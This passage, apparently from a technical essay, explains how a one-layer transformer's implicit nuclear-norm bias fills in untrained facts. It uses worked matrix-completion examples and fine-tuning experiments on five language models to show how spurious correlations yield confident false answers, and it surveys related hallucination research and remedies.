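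The regression results are still a reason to be cautious about the unproved step, because the conjecture there was also plausible and held in a special case, but failed in general. However, the choice between norm and rank may matter less for explaining what the factorized model infers than it does in regression. The small table of four people has rank 3 when all the languages are filled in correctly and rank 4 when the test-implication block is left blank, so a preference for low rank would also count against leaving the block blank.

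### How long the bias takes to appear

All the results about margins describe a limit that training approaches very slowly. For linear models, Soudry and colleagues find that the loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, while the distance between the current direction and the final one typically shrinks only as 1/log t. Huang and colleagues' main experiment runs for 20,000 steps, and the natural logarithm of 20,000 is about 10. Halving the remaining distance at that rate would require the logarithm to reach 20, which takes about 400 million steps, and the loss would fall by a factor of 20,000 in that time.

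Lyu and Li observed the slow approach in image classifiers that they trained on handwritten digits. The normalized margin was still rising slowly after 10,000 passes through the data. It rose faster when they increased the learning rate as the loss fell, which brought the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ after 9,000 passes.

The starting weights don't appear in these limits because weights that grow without bound eventually become much larger than their starting values. This can take a long time. If the trained entries of the merged model grew exactly as log t, an unrelated starting value of 1 would still be a tenth of their size after 20,000 steps. A larger starting value takes longer to become negligible, and until then it can determine the model's answer to a question on which training has no effect.

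In the factorized model, the size of the starting weights also affects how training proceeds. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the entries of the table W. Under gradient flow, the merged model's table changes at the rate −G. For the factorized model, the chain rule gives

dW/dt = −G W_V W_Vᵀ − W_O W_Oᵀ G.

The matrix W_V W_Vᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of lists in W_V, including Alice's with Raul's. When their lists point in similar directions, the first term adds part of every change in Alice's column to Raul's, so a training statement about Alice's language can alter the scores for Raul's language.

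If both matrices start with large random weights and have a large inner dimension, the lists of different tokens are nearly perpendicular. W_V W_Vᵀ and W_O W_Oᵀ are then close to multiples of the identity matrix, so the table changes almost exactly as in the merged model, but faster. The model can fit the training statements before its lists have turned enough for Alice's to resemble Raul's. Researchers call this effect lazy training. Li and colleagues mention that large starting weights can cause it and that it can lower accuracy on test data.

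With small starting weights, training determines the directions of the lists from early on. The starting weights can't be exactly zero, because both terms of the formula would then be zero and the table would never change. Lyu and Li's theorem applies to both large and small starting weights once the training loss is low enough, so large starting weights can delay the rise of the normalized margin but not prevent it. The theorem doesn't limit how long training can take to get Raul's language right, and a run that stops early may still reflect its starting weights more than its implicit bias.

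## How the favoured weights fill in facts that were never trained

If Huang and colleagues' conjecture about global minima holds, the factorized model ends up with the smallest-nuclear-norm table among those that give every training answer a margin of at least 1. Finding this table's entries for Raul's language is a matrix completion problem. The usual example is film ratings, with a row for each viewer, a column for each film and most entries missing. Because people's tastes depend on a few factors, such as genre, the complete matrix should consist of a few shared patterns. A common method therefore picks the completion with the smallest nuclear norm.

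In the toy task, the missing part is the test-implication block. The problem differs from film ratings in two ways. Film ratings give exact values for the known entries, whereas the training statements only require the right answer to lead each wrong one by at least 1. The missing entries also form a solid block, whereas the standard guarantees of exact recovery assume that they are scattered at random. A small nuclear norm might therefore fill the block only partly, and finding out how far requires a calculation.

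### One training subject and one test subject

The smallest case has four numbers. The two examples below are simplified illustrations and not steps in Huang and colleagues' proof, although the same small matrix turns up inside it. Each number is the lead that a person's column gives to the right answer over a wrong one:

| | Training subject (Alice) | Test subject (Raul) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact (city) | 1 | 1 |
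| Implication (language) | 1 | x |

Training requires the first three leads to be at least 1, and here they are exactly 1. No training statement includes Raul's language, so x can be anything. If x is 0, the model scores all languages equally for Raul, and if x is 1, his language leads by as much as Alice's does.

The nuclear norm of a two-by-two matrix is easy to compute. It is the sum σ₁ + σ₂ of the two singular values, whose squares add up to the sum of the squared entries. Their product is the absolute value of the determinant (one diagonal's product minus the other's). Therefore

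(σ₁ + σ₂)² = (sum of squared entries) + 2 |determinant|.

Here the squared entries add up to 3 + x² and the determinant is x − 1. For x up to 1, the squared nuclear norm is

3 + x² + 2(1 − x) = 4 + (1 − x)².

The nuclear norm falls steadily from √5, or about 2.24, at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. Beyond that point the determinant changes sign and the norm rises as 1 + x. Minimizing the nuclear norm therefore fills the gap completely. The squared Frobenius norm is 3 + x², which is smallest at x = 0, so minimizing it leaves the gap empty.

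Setting the missing entry to 1 makes both rows (1, 1), so one pattern covers both the city and the language, whereas leaving it at 0 gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), which need two patterns.

### One training subject for every four test subjects

Raul usually has company. Suppose that each city has one training subject and four test subjects. The matrix now has five columns, and the four test columns are identical. We can replace them with a single column multiplied by √4 = 2 without changing the singular values, because these depend only on the products of the rows with each other and with themselves. Four copies of a column contribute exactly as much to those products as one column of twice the size. The matrix becomes

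| | Training subject | Four test subjects combined |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | 1 | 2 |
| Implication | 1 | 2x |

The squared entries add up to 6 + 4x² and the determinant is 2x − 2, so for x up to 1 the squared nuclear norm is 9 + (2x − 1)². The nuclear norm is therefore √10 at both x = 0 and x = 1, and its minimum is 3, at x = ½.

| x | Nuclear norm, one test subject | Squared Frobenius norm, one test subject | Nuclear norm, four test subjects | Squared Frobenius norm, four test subjects |
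|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 3 | 3.16 | 6 |
| ½ | 2.06 | 3.25 | 3 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.16 | 10 |

With four test subjects, filling the gap completely is no better than leaving it empty, and the best choice is halfway. For m_train training subjects and m_test test subjects per city, the same calculation gives a squared nuclear norm of

(√m_train + √m_test)² + (x√m_test − √m_train)²

for x up to 1. The second term vanishes at x = √(m_train/m_test). If there are more training subjects than test subjects, this value would be above 1, where the formula no longer applies and the norm is already rising, so the minimum stays at x = 1. The best x is therefore √(m_train/m_test), capped at 1.

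The formula also shows why x is never zero. Raising x from zero makes the rows more alike, which reduces the squared norm by 2x√(m_train m_test). The new entries add only m_test x², which is negligible when x is small. A small positive x therefore always gives a lower norm than x = 0, however few training subjects there are. The norm stops falling once a further increase in x would add as much through the new entries as it removes by making the rows more alike.

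Here a preference for low rank and a preference for a small nuclear norm would give different results. At x = ½ the four-subject matrix has singular values of about 2.62 and 0.38, so its rank is 2. At x = 1 the matrix has rank 1 for any number of test subjects. If training minimized rank, as some work on matrix factorization suggests for regression, it would give Raul's language the same strength as Alice's. Minimizing the nuclear norm makes Raul's weaker whenever test subjects are in the majority. Comparing the two blocks in a fully trained model could therefore help distinguish the two biases.

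### The theorem about test questions

The second theorem of Huang and colleagues states the same result for the full task, with any number n > 1 of fact-implication pairs. If W is a solution of the nuclear-norm problem, then, under a regularity condition, every test question and every wrong answer a′ satisfy

h₍ₛ,ᵣ₎,ₐ′(W) ≥ min(√(m_train/m_test), 1).

If W instead solves the Frobenius-norm problem, the margin of the right implication over every other implication is exactly zero. The factorized model's solution therefore ranks Raul's language first, while the merged model's solution scores all the languages equally for him.

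The proof for the factorized model starts from the task's symmetry. Swapping Paris with Berlin, French with German, and the residents of one city with those of the other gives the same task with different labels. So does swapping two training subjects from the same city, or two test subjects. Each swap only reorders rows and columns, which leaves the singular values unchanged. So if a table solves the problem, every relabelled version of it does too.

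Averaging all these versions gives a table that still satisfies the constraints, because they are linear in W. Its nuclear norm is no larger, because the norm is convex, so the norm of an average never exceeds the average of the norms. The averaged table is therefore also a solution, and it treats all cities alike. Within each block of subjects, it has one value wherever a person meets their own city or language and another value everywhere else. Each relation has one value for all cities and one for all languages. In the main experiment, this reduces the 40 × 82 = 3,280 entries that matter to 12 unknown numbers.

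The singular values of such a table come in two groups. Two of them belong to patterns that are the same for every city and only separate cities in general from languages in general. The others belong to patterns that distinguish one city from another. There are n − 1 independent ways to do this, and by symmetry each contributes the same pair of singular values. That pair comes from a two-by-two matrix of leads, the same one as in the illustrations:

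| | Training subjects | Test subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | p√m_train | f√m_test |
| Implication | q√m_train | g√m_test |

Here p, f and q are the leads in the three trained blocks, which must be at least 1, and g is the lead in the test-implication block. The illustrations set the first three to 1 in advance, but the proof has to show that larger values wouldn't help. When test subjects are in the majority, this matrix alone does not force p to be 1, because p can rise somewhat above 1 without increasing the sum of the matrix's singular values, as long as g rises with it. The patterns shared by all cities rule this out, because their contribution is smallest only when the training subjects' facts and implications are equally strong. That makes p equal to q, and q has to be 1.

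The smallest possible nuclear norm is then

√n + (n − 1)(√m_train + √m_test) when m_test ≥ m_train,

and √n + (n − 1)√(2(m_train + m_test)) otherwise. For the main experiment, with 20 cities and one training subject for every three test subjects, this comes to about 56.4. Leaving the test-implication block blank would give 59.7, and filling it to full strength 58.2. The bias that supplies 60 missing languages therefore rests on a reduction of less than 6 percent in the nuclear norm.

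### What the solution looks like

The minimization also gives the weights themselves. Write ρ for min(√(m_train/m_test), 1). The factorized solution is

| | Training subject | Test subject | lives in | speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own city | 1 − 1/n | 1 − 1/n | ½ | −½ |
| Any other city | −1/n | −1/n | ½ | −½ |
| The person's own language | 1 − 1/n | ρ(1 − 1/n) | −½ | ½ |
| Any other language | −1/n | −ρ/n | −½ | ½ |

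The merged solution is the same except that the test-implication block (the two language entries for test subjects) contains zeros. The whole table keeps growing in scale during training, and only its direction converges.

We can check the theorem by adding up entries. In the main experiment, n is 20 and ρ is √(1/3), or about 0.58. For "Raul speaks", the factorized solution gives French a score of 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05, every other language about 0.47, and Raul's own city, Paris, 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. French therefore scores about 0.58 higher than the other languages and 0.60 higher than Paris. The smaller margin equals ρ, so the theorem's lower bound is exact.

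The merged solution gives all 20 languages 0.5 and Paris 0.45. It ranks languages above cities, as the question requires, but the languages lead Paris, Raul's own city, by only 1/n. The word "speaks" favours all languages equally, while Raul's column still favours Paris. The proof is shorter for the merged problem because the squared Frobenius norm is strictly convex and can have only one minimum. Averaging over relabellings then shows that this minimum is symmetric, and setting the test-implication block to zero minimises the sum of squares.

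Huang and colleagues also solved both problems numerically for a task with 12 subjects and three cities. Each city had three training subjects and one test subject, so ρ was 1. The solutions matched the patterns in the trained models. All but three of the nuclear-norm solution's singular values were practically zero, so each token could be represented by three numbers and drawn as an arrow in three-dimensional space.

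In that drawing, the arrows for all 12 people lie in one plane. The arrows for "lives in" and "speaks" are perpendicular to the plane and point in opposite directions. Adding a person's arrow to a relation's arrow gives a direction close to that of the right answer, with a cosine above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Raul's arrow points in the same direction as those of everyone else in Paris, and adding the "speaks" arrow tilts it away from the city and towards the language.

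The closed form also gives the rank of the solution, which is n when ρ is 1 and 2n − 1 when ρ is smaller. The theorem that leads to the nuclear norm requires an inner dimension at least as large as this rank. The main run meets this condition, with an inner dimension of 128 and a rank of 39. In the runs with smaller inner dimensions, three of every four subjects were training subjects and the rank was 20. The model still generalized with an inner dimension of 4, but the theorem does not cover that result.

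### The regularity condition

Averaging proves that a symmetric solution exists. A claim about every test question also requires that it be the only solution, because a less symmetric one might give Raul a larger margin than ρ and Omar a smaller one. Huang and colleagues rule out other solutions with an assumption, stated only in the appendix, that any solution either has the symmetric form or has at least one column whose entries don't add up to zero. They call the second kind nondegenerate and prove that it can't occur alongside the symmetric solution.

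This assumption is stronger than it looks. Adding the same number to every entry in Alice's column changes the scores of all answers about her by the same amount, so the margins stay the same. We can therefore subtract each column's average from its entries and still satisfy every constraint. This removes one component from the matrix, which lowers the nuclear norm unless the averages were already zero. Every solution must therefore have columns that sum to zero, which rules out the assumption's second option. The assumption thus requires all solutions to have the symmetric form, which is most of what the uniqueness proof is meant to establish.

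Part of the result holds without the assumption. Averaging any solution over all the relabellings gives a symmetric solution, and the minimization shows that there is only one of those. So in every solution, the right language's lead over the wrong ones, averaged across all test subjects and all wrong languages, is ρ. The assumption is needed only to go from this average to each single question. The numerical solution supports that step in one small case, but the solver returns only one solution, which doesn't show that no others exist.

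### How few examples are enough

The bound depends only on the ratio of training subjects to test subjects, not on the number of cities or the total number of people, and it is positive even if each city has only one training subject. Huang and colleagues conclude that out-of-context reasoning is sample-efficient, meaning it needs few examples. They use this to explain why the large models in their fine-tuning experiments learned a link from four training subjects per pair. Those experiments had 16 test subjects per pair, which gives the same one-to-four ratio as the second illustration, so ρ would be ½ for both true and false associations.

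Only the ratio of training subjects to test subjects matters, so 100 and 400 give the same margin as one and four. The model's inference about Raul becomes weaker if it learns about more Parisians whose language is not in the training data, even though these people provide no evidence against French. The table would have to store a language entry for each of them, and the penalty for those entries grows faster than the reduction from matching rows.

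| Training subjects : test subjects | Test margin, when the smallest training margin is 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.58 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 : 25 | 0.20 |
| 1 : 100 | 0.10 |

A small positive margin ranks French first but can leave its probability low. Suppose there are 20 languages and training has scaled up the solution until the smallest training margin is 10. With three test subjects for every training subject, the model gives Raul's language a probability of about 94 percent. With 100 test subjects for every training subject, that probability falls to about 12 percent, still higher than for any other answer.

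More training raises these probabilities, but it can take very long. Suppose the weights already have their final direction and the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. The test loss then falls approximately in proportion to 1/t^ρ. Reducing it tenfold takes about 54 times as many steps when ρ is 0.58, and ten billion times as many when ρ is 0.1. Real runs use other optimizers and start from other directions, so these figures are only a rough guide to how strongly the ratio ρ matters.

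Since the theorem describes only the limit of training, "sample-efficient" refers to the number of people in the data, not the amount of computation. The result also relies on the toy task's clean, balanced data. With only one training subject per city, the model would have no evidence linking Paris to French if the one Parisian spoke German.

### A shortcut through shared structure

The earlier theory linking multi-step reasoning to multiple layers concerns facts in the prompt. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky study a simple lookup. If the prompt ends with A, the model has to find the previous A and repeat the token that followed it. They prove that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to do this.

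In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the same three researchers extend the task to chains of lookups, where each lookup starts from the result of the one before. They show that a chain of k lookups needs at most log₂ k + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, so a chain of eight needs at most five. Assuming an unproved conjecture, they also show that the number of layers must grow at about this rate for long chains, unless the layers themselves become much larger.

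The one-layer model doesn't contradict any of this, because it never performs a lookup in the prompt. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that a single layer fails at the lookup task if its size grows more slowly than the prompt length. Prompts in the toy task always have three tokens, so this limit doesn't apply.

The model relies on the shortcut described earlier, which works because the facts and implications of the training subjects share a pattern. Alice's column links Paris with French, and the favoured weights reuse part of that pattern to store Raul's city, so they also link him to French. The model never represents the rule that people in Paris speak French as something it could apply to a new person. If Zoe appears in no training statement, her column contains nothing about cities or languages. Telling the model in the prompt that she lives in Paris wouldn't help, because no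 training statement had a city in its prompt, so the column for Paris is also untrained.

The shared pattern also differs from a rule in that it has no direction. "Whoever lives in Paris speaks French" does not imply that whoever speaks French lives in Paris, but the nuclear norm stays the same if we swap the rows for cities with the rows for languages. If the training data gave some people's languages and left out their cities, the same calculation would place those who speak French in Paris, with a margin set by the same ratio. This happens to be correct in the toy task, because cities and languages match one to one. Matrix completion makes both inferences in the same way, while a model that applied the rule as a deduction would have grounds only for the first.

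## How the same process produces confident false answers

In the toy task, a rule about spoken languages and a rule about programming languages differ only in their token labels. If we replace "speaks" with "codes in", French with Java, and German with Python throughout the training data, gradient descent produces the same table from the same starting weights, and Java gets the same margin for Raul that French had.

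The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a cause from a coincidence. Living in Paris helps explain why Alice speaks French, but not why she codes in Java. The training data only list who has which attributes, so they don't show what would change if Alice moved to Berlin. Huang and colleagues conclude that a language model easily links facts and implications that occur together, and that it can hallucinate when the co-occurrence does not reflect causation.

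This also affects how we should judge the merged model, which leaves the test-implication block blank and scores all the answers equally for Raul. If people's programming languages follow from their cities, that is a failure. But if nothing in the data bears on which language Raul uses, equal scores are correct and the factorized model is wrong. The preference for a small nuclear norm therefore helps or harms depending on whether the link between city and language is real.

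### Why the false answers are confident

A confident answer here is one with a high probability. The weights keep growing during training, so any positive margin grows too, and the softmax turns it into a probability that approaches 1.

The closed-form solution shows how this happens. Take five fact-implication pairs with four test subjects for every training subject, which gives a relative test margin of ½. As training scales up the solution, the probabilities of the intended answers are:

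| Smallest training margin | "Alice codes in Java" (trained) | "Raul codes in Java" (never trained) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 34% |
| 5 | 97% | 72% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 97% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | 99.98% |

The probability of the untrained answer stays below that of the trained one but approaches the same limit. At a training margin of 10, the model's probabilities for a statement it trained on and one it never saw differ by only three percentage points.

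The toy model also has no way to abstain. Its softmax covers only the listed facts and implications, so their probabilities always add to one. An even split of probability among them is the closest it can come to "I don't know". Adding "I don't know" to the list of answers wouldn't help by itself. Unless it were the right answer in some training statement, it would be wrong for every training question, and gradient descent would push its score down.

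### The experiment on five language models

Huang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in five pretrained models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, OLMo-7B and Qwen-2-7B. They divided their 100 invented names equally among five fact-implication pairs, with four training subjects and 16 test subjects for each pair. Each model trained on all 100 facts and 20 of the implications, and was tested on the remaining 80 implications.

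They repeated this for five kinds of link. The first was the real link between where people live and what they speak, with people in Tokyo, Beijing, Mumbai, Paris or Berlin speaking the local language. The second used the same cities and languages but matched every city with a wrong language. The other three linked country of birth to programming language, profession to disliked colour, and sport to taste in music. A typical pair of statements was "Daniel Gray was born in Brazil" and "Daniel Gray codes in Assembly".

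The researchers fine-tuned each model with AdamW for 100 passes through the data. They ranked ten candidates, the five facts and the five implications, by the probability the model gave them. Rank 0 means the intended answer came first. The table gives the mean rank over the test questions, averaged over three runs with different random seeds, with the standard error in brackets.

| Link | Gemma | Llama | Mistral | OLMo | Qwen |
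|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City–language (real) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.07 (0.03) | 0.13 (0.01) |
| City–language (wrong) | 0.19 (0.20) | 1.18 (0.61) | 2.10 (0.01) | 1.33 (0.49) | 4.55 (2.33) |
| Country–code | 0.19 (0.07) | 0.77 (0.10) | 1.48 (0.52) | 0.15 (0.13) | 3.63 (1.10) |
| Profession–colour | 1.64 (0.01) | 0.93 (0.21) | 1.15 (0.56) | 1.84 (0.23) | 0.82 (0.34) |
| Sport–music | 0.56 (0.01) | 0.63 (0.22) | 1.28 (0.13) | 0.17 (0.01) | 0.40 (0.08) |

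The models ranked the right language first almost every time with the real link, while the mean ranks for the four fictitious links ranged from 0.15 to 4.55. Huang and colleagues interpret both outcomes as the result of the same mechanism. They attribute the better results for the real link to its agreement with what the models learned in pretraining.

If a model ordered the ten candidates at random, the intended answer's mean rank would be 4.5. A model that had learned only that "codes in" is followed by a programming language would put all five languages ahead of all five countries. If it then ranked the languages in the same order for everyone, the mean rank would be exactly 2, whatever the order, because each language is the intended answer for the same number of people. A mean rank clearly below 2 therefore requires the model to have linked particular people to particular answers.

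By this standard, three of the 20 fictitious results show no clear link: Qwen's 4.55 and 3.63 and Mistral's 2.10. Qwen's three runs with the wrong languages also differed widely, with a standard error of 2.33. Another five results, including OLMo's 1.84 for profession and colour, are less than two standard errors below 2, and the remaining 12 are further below. So most of the fictitious results support the claim, and every model shows the effect clearly for at least one link. But the effect is less uniform than a single mechanism suggests, since all five links would give identical results in the toy model.

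The researchers tried six learning rates for each model and each link and reported the one with the lowest test rank, which also makes these results look stronger. They note that the effect is sensitive to the learning rate. The table therefore shows how strong the association can be under favourable conditions, not how often it arises in ordinary fine-tuning.

The fictitious links are nonetheless better evidence for the theory than the real one. A model that learns that Raul lives in Paris could answer "French" from pretraining alone, without using anything it learned about Alice, but pretraining would give it no reason to answer that someone born in Brazil codes in Assembly.

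Mean rank does not measure confidence, because an answer can rank first among ten with a probability of only 11 percent. Huang and colleagues don't report the probabilities. The ranking also leaves out every continuation not on the list, so a model could get a perfect score even if its most likely output was something else. The experiment shows that fine-tuning made the false answers more likely than the other listed answers, but the claim that such answers become near-certain is based on the toy model.

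### A test with real names

Huang and colleagues also ran a version with names from PopQA, a large collection of factual questions. They took 500 of its subjects and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. Half of the subjects were training subjects. The statements were in question-and-answer form. Because the people were real, the new facts could conflict with what the models had already learned about them.

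There were now 20 candidates, so a model that knew only that the question called for a sport would have a mean rank of 4.5. All five models did better:

| Gemma | Llama | Mistral | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (0.27) | 2.29 (4.26) | 1.36 (0.70) | 1.41 (0.29) | 3.30 (0.62) |

The figures for Llama contain a mistake, because ranks can't be negative and three ranks that average 2.29 therefore can't have a standard error above 2.29. Qwen's result is about two standard errors below 4.5, which is weak evidence of a link. The other three results are clear. The names were real, but the link between birthplace and sport was as artificial as before, so the experiment didn't test correlations that occur in real text.

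### Whether "hallucination" is the right word

A model that says Daniel Gray codes in Assembly has followed the evidence it had. All four training subjects who shared his country coded in Assembly, and the subjects in each of the other four countries also shared a language. If each of the 20 people had picked one of the five languages at random, the chance of a one-to-one match between countries and languages would be about one in 800 billion. A statistician who knew nothing about programmers would conclude that country and language are related. On this view, the model is doing ordinary induction, and its answer counts as a "hallucination" because of what the experimenters intended, not because the inference is faulty.

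The scoring supports this objection. For both the real and the fictitious links, Huang and colleagues count the answer that follows the pattern as correct and a lower rank as better performance. Daniel Gray doesn't exist, so no fact about his programming could make the answer false.

The label "hallucination" also doesn't fit the usual definitions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mentions a common alternative, statements with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. An answer about an invented person is hard to classify under the first definition. Under the second, a strict reader would also have to call "Raul speaks French" a hallucination, because the training data doesn't state it.

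*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* describes similar behaviour as a success. The researchers assigned each continent an arbitrary animal as its emblem and fine-tuned models on the emblems of some places, without stating the rule. A model that had learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab, for example, then had to pick the crab for Munich. The researchers call a correct answer "generalization". They also suggest that many authors may be wrong to assume that a model should state only what is in its training data or strictly follows from it, because useful inferences are often only probable. However, their prompts presented the emblems as part of a novel, so the model was learning about a fictional world, where an arbitrary rule is harmless.

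A sensible reader told only that Alice lives in France and codes in Java, and that Raul lives in France, would not conclude that Raul codes in Java. People know that a country doesn't determine a programming language, and a pretrained model has read enough text to contain the same information. Huang and colleagues call the conclusion a hallucination because it treats co-occurrence as a causal link.

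The inference about Java is bad because the association wouldn't hold for people outside the training data. An association doesn't have to be causal to support a good inference. A falling barometer, for example, doesn't cause rain but is a good reason to expect it.

A better criticism of the model is that it becomes nearly certain after one example, even though its guess may be reasonable induction. In the toy task, one example per city leads to the same certainty as a hundred if the ratio of training to test subjects is the same. In a simple statistical estimate, certainty grows with the number of examples. Suppose there are five languages, we start with no preference among them, and we consider each city separately. After one Java programmer in Paris, the estimated probability that the next Parisian also uses Java is one third. After four it is 56 percent, and after a hundred it is 96 percent.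 The factorized model's probability approaches 100 percent in all three cases, given enough training.

### Links with exceptions

These results all concern links without exceptions. Real correlations are usually partial. For example, 60 percent of the programmers in one city might use Java, compared with 30 percent in another. Huang and colleagues don't analyse partial correlations in their theorems or experiments.

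The toy model could still fit such data perfectly, because each person has their own column, where training can store an exception. The training loss would still approach zero and the weights would still grow. But the closed-form solution relies on treating all the training subjects in a city alike, and exceptions break that symmetry, so the theorem gives no margin for Raul when one Parisian in four differs from the rest. This matters for judging the risk because a spurious link in ordinary text would rarely be perfect.

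### Other explanations of false answers

Researchers have explained false answers in several other ways, and most of these explanations concern different errors.

One common error is that a model loses facts it already had. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which answers a version of Google's PaLM 2 could already produce, then fine-tuned it on question-answer pairs. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and once it had learned them, its answers to other questions got worse. When they trained it only on unknown facts and stopped early, it still answered 95.6 percent of the questions in its best-known category correctly, but after 50 passes through the data it answered only 55.8 percent correctly. When they trained it on well-known facts instead, it stayed above 98 percent throughout. The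 toy model can't show this loss because it starts with no knowledge.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that a model with no relevant knowledge falls back on a blind guess, which reflects the typical answer to the unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. They tested this on multiple-choice questions with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. When the right answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions drifted towards the same split.

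A blind guess does not depend on who the question is about, so in the five-model experiment it would put the languages in the same order for everyone, giving a mean rank of 2. The results well below 2 therefore need a further explanation, such as Huang and colleagues' proposal that the guess for Daniel Gray depends on his country.

New information can also spread to unrelated questions. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 unusual texts, one at a time. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also used "vermilion" for polluted water, sand and human skin. They call this priming. It was strongest when the key word had a probability below about one in a thousand before training. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the pattern. In the toy model's table, this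 resembles an entry in the column for a relation, which raises one answer for every subject. The Java error instead involves the subjects' own columns. But Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism behind priming.

*Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (2025), by Peng, An and colleagues, gives the explanation closest to Huang and colleagues'. They found that a model's scores for "X lives in the country of" are often close to a linear function of its scores for "X lives in the city of", so teaching the model someone's city also changes its answer about their country. The new answer is right if the function links Paris with France, but wrong if it links Indianapolis with India, as it did in one of their examples. These bad links were in the model before fine-tuning, whereas the link between Brazil and Assembly comes from the fine-tuning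 data.

One of their experiments also qualifies the claim that labels don't matter. They replaced the inner layers of a Llama 3 model with a simple average and one small network, then trained the resulting model on 1,024 paired statements about cities and countries. It inferred the right country in 97.66 percent of cases with the true pairs, but the figure was 22.66 percent when they switched the countries around. In Huang and colleagues' toy model, such a switch would make no difference.

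Peng and colleagues' model kept its pretrained vocabulary vectors, in which related words such as Paris and France can already resemble each other. One-hot vectors rule out such resemblance. Peng and colleagues say the generalization disappeared after the switch, but 22.66 percent is still far above the random level of 0.78 percent that they report for city and country in the full model. Their result suggests that false links are harder to learn than true ones, but can still be learned.

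Kalai and colleagues' argument is the most general, since it doesn't depend on the architecture. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. Take a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If err_sort is the share that it sorts wrongly, then the share of errors in the text that the model writes satisfies

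err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, no pattern helps with the sorting, so err_sort is large, while |V|/|E| is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. One consequence is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

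Kalai and colleagues explain errors about facts that follow no pattern, while Huang and colleagues explain errors a model makes by applying a pattern where it doesn't hold. Both explanations can apply to the same question. If programmers' languages are arbitrary, the statistical argument implies that a model will often be wrong about them, but not which wrong answer it will give. The toy model predicts that the wrong answer will be the language of other people from the same place.

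*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* also uses the word "hallucination" in a result about a small model, but the word there refers to nearly the opposite failure, in which stored facts stay inaccessible after fine-tuning.

### Remedies

Huang and colleagues leave the problem of preventing false links for future work. Researchers have tested remedies for the other errors, and the toy model gives some indication of how well those remedies might transfer.

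Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early avoided most of the damage to existing knowledge, and so did removing unknown facts from the data. Removing unknown facts doesn't help when the goal is to teach the model something new. In the toy model, early stopping would keep the probabilities of both "Raul codes in Java" and "Raul speaks French" from approaching 1. Training handles both cases the same way, so any change to the training procedure alone, including a switch to the merged model, weakens true and false inferences equally. Removing only the false ones requires added information about which links are real.

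Both of Sun and colleagues' methods aim to stop a new word from spreading. The first adds text that leads up to a surprising statement in smaller steps, so its key word is less unexpected. In a test on the 48 texts with the strongest priming, this reduced the priming score by a median of 75 percent in PaLM 2 and about 50 percent in Gemma and Llama. The second discards the largest 8 percent of weight changes and keeps the rest. Priming in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96 percent, and the model still remembered the new text. Sun and colleagues call this second result puzzling. Neither test involved links between two attributes of a person.

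In 2026, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* tested self-distillation, which penalizes a model for moving away from its earlier output probabilities while it learns new facts. This reduced errors about facts from pretraining. Freezing some of the model's weights also helped when it didn't need new facts. The paper attributes much of the forgetting to interference between facts with overlapping representations. Overlap also leads to the inference about Raul, whose list of numbers in the value matrix resembles Alice's. But self-distillation protects answers the model already had, and it had none about Raul before fine-tuning.

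Other remedies encourage a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kang and colleagues replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", and the model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. Spreading the same number of "I don't know" answers at random over the training data didn't have this effect. They also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards instead of fixed answers. A right answer scored 2 points, a wrong one −3 and abstaining 0, so guessing scored better than abstaining on average only if the model was right more than 60 percent of the time. The model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions, but it guessed when abstaining also scored −3.

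Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose changing the main tests' scoring so that it no longer penalizes admitting uncertainty.

These methods work best when the model's probabilities show that it is guessing, and a learned false link removes that signal. In the table above, the model assigns a probability of 97 percent to "Raul codes in Java" once the smallest training margin reaches 10, far above the 60 percent at which guessing becomes worthwhile.

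## Reversed and two-step inferences under the same analysis

A language model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" usually fails to identify Bob's wife. A model trained on "Alice's mother is Carol" and "Carol works in Rome" usually fails to identify where Alice's mother works, unless it first outputs Carol's name. The training data supports both conclusions far more strongly than it supports the one about Raul's language. The nuclear-norm problem explains why the model doesn't learn to make these inferences, and why adding uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" can help it do so.

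### The reversal curse

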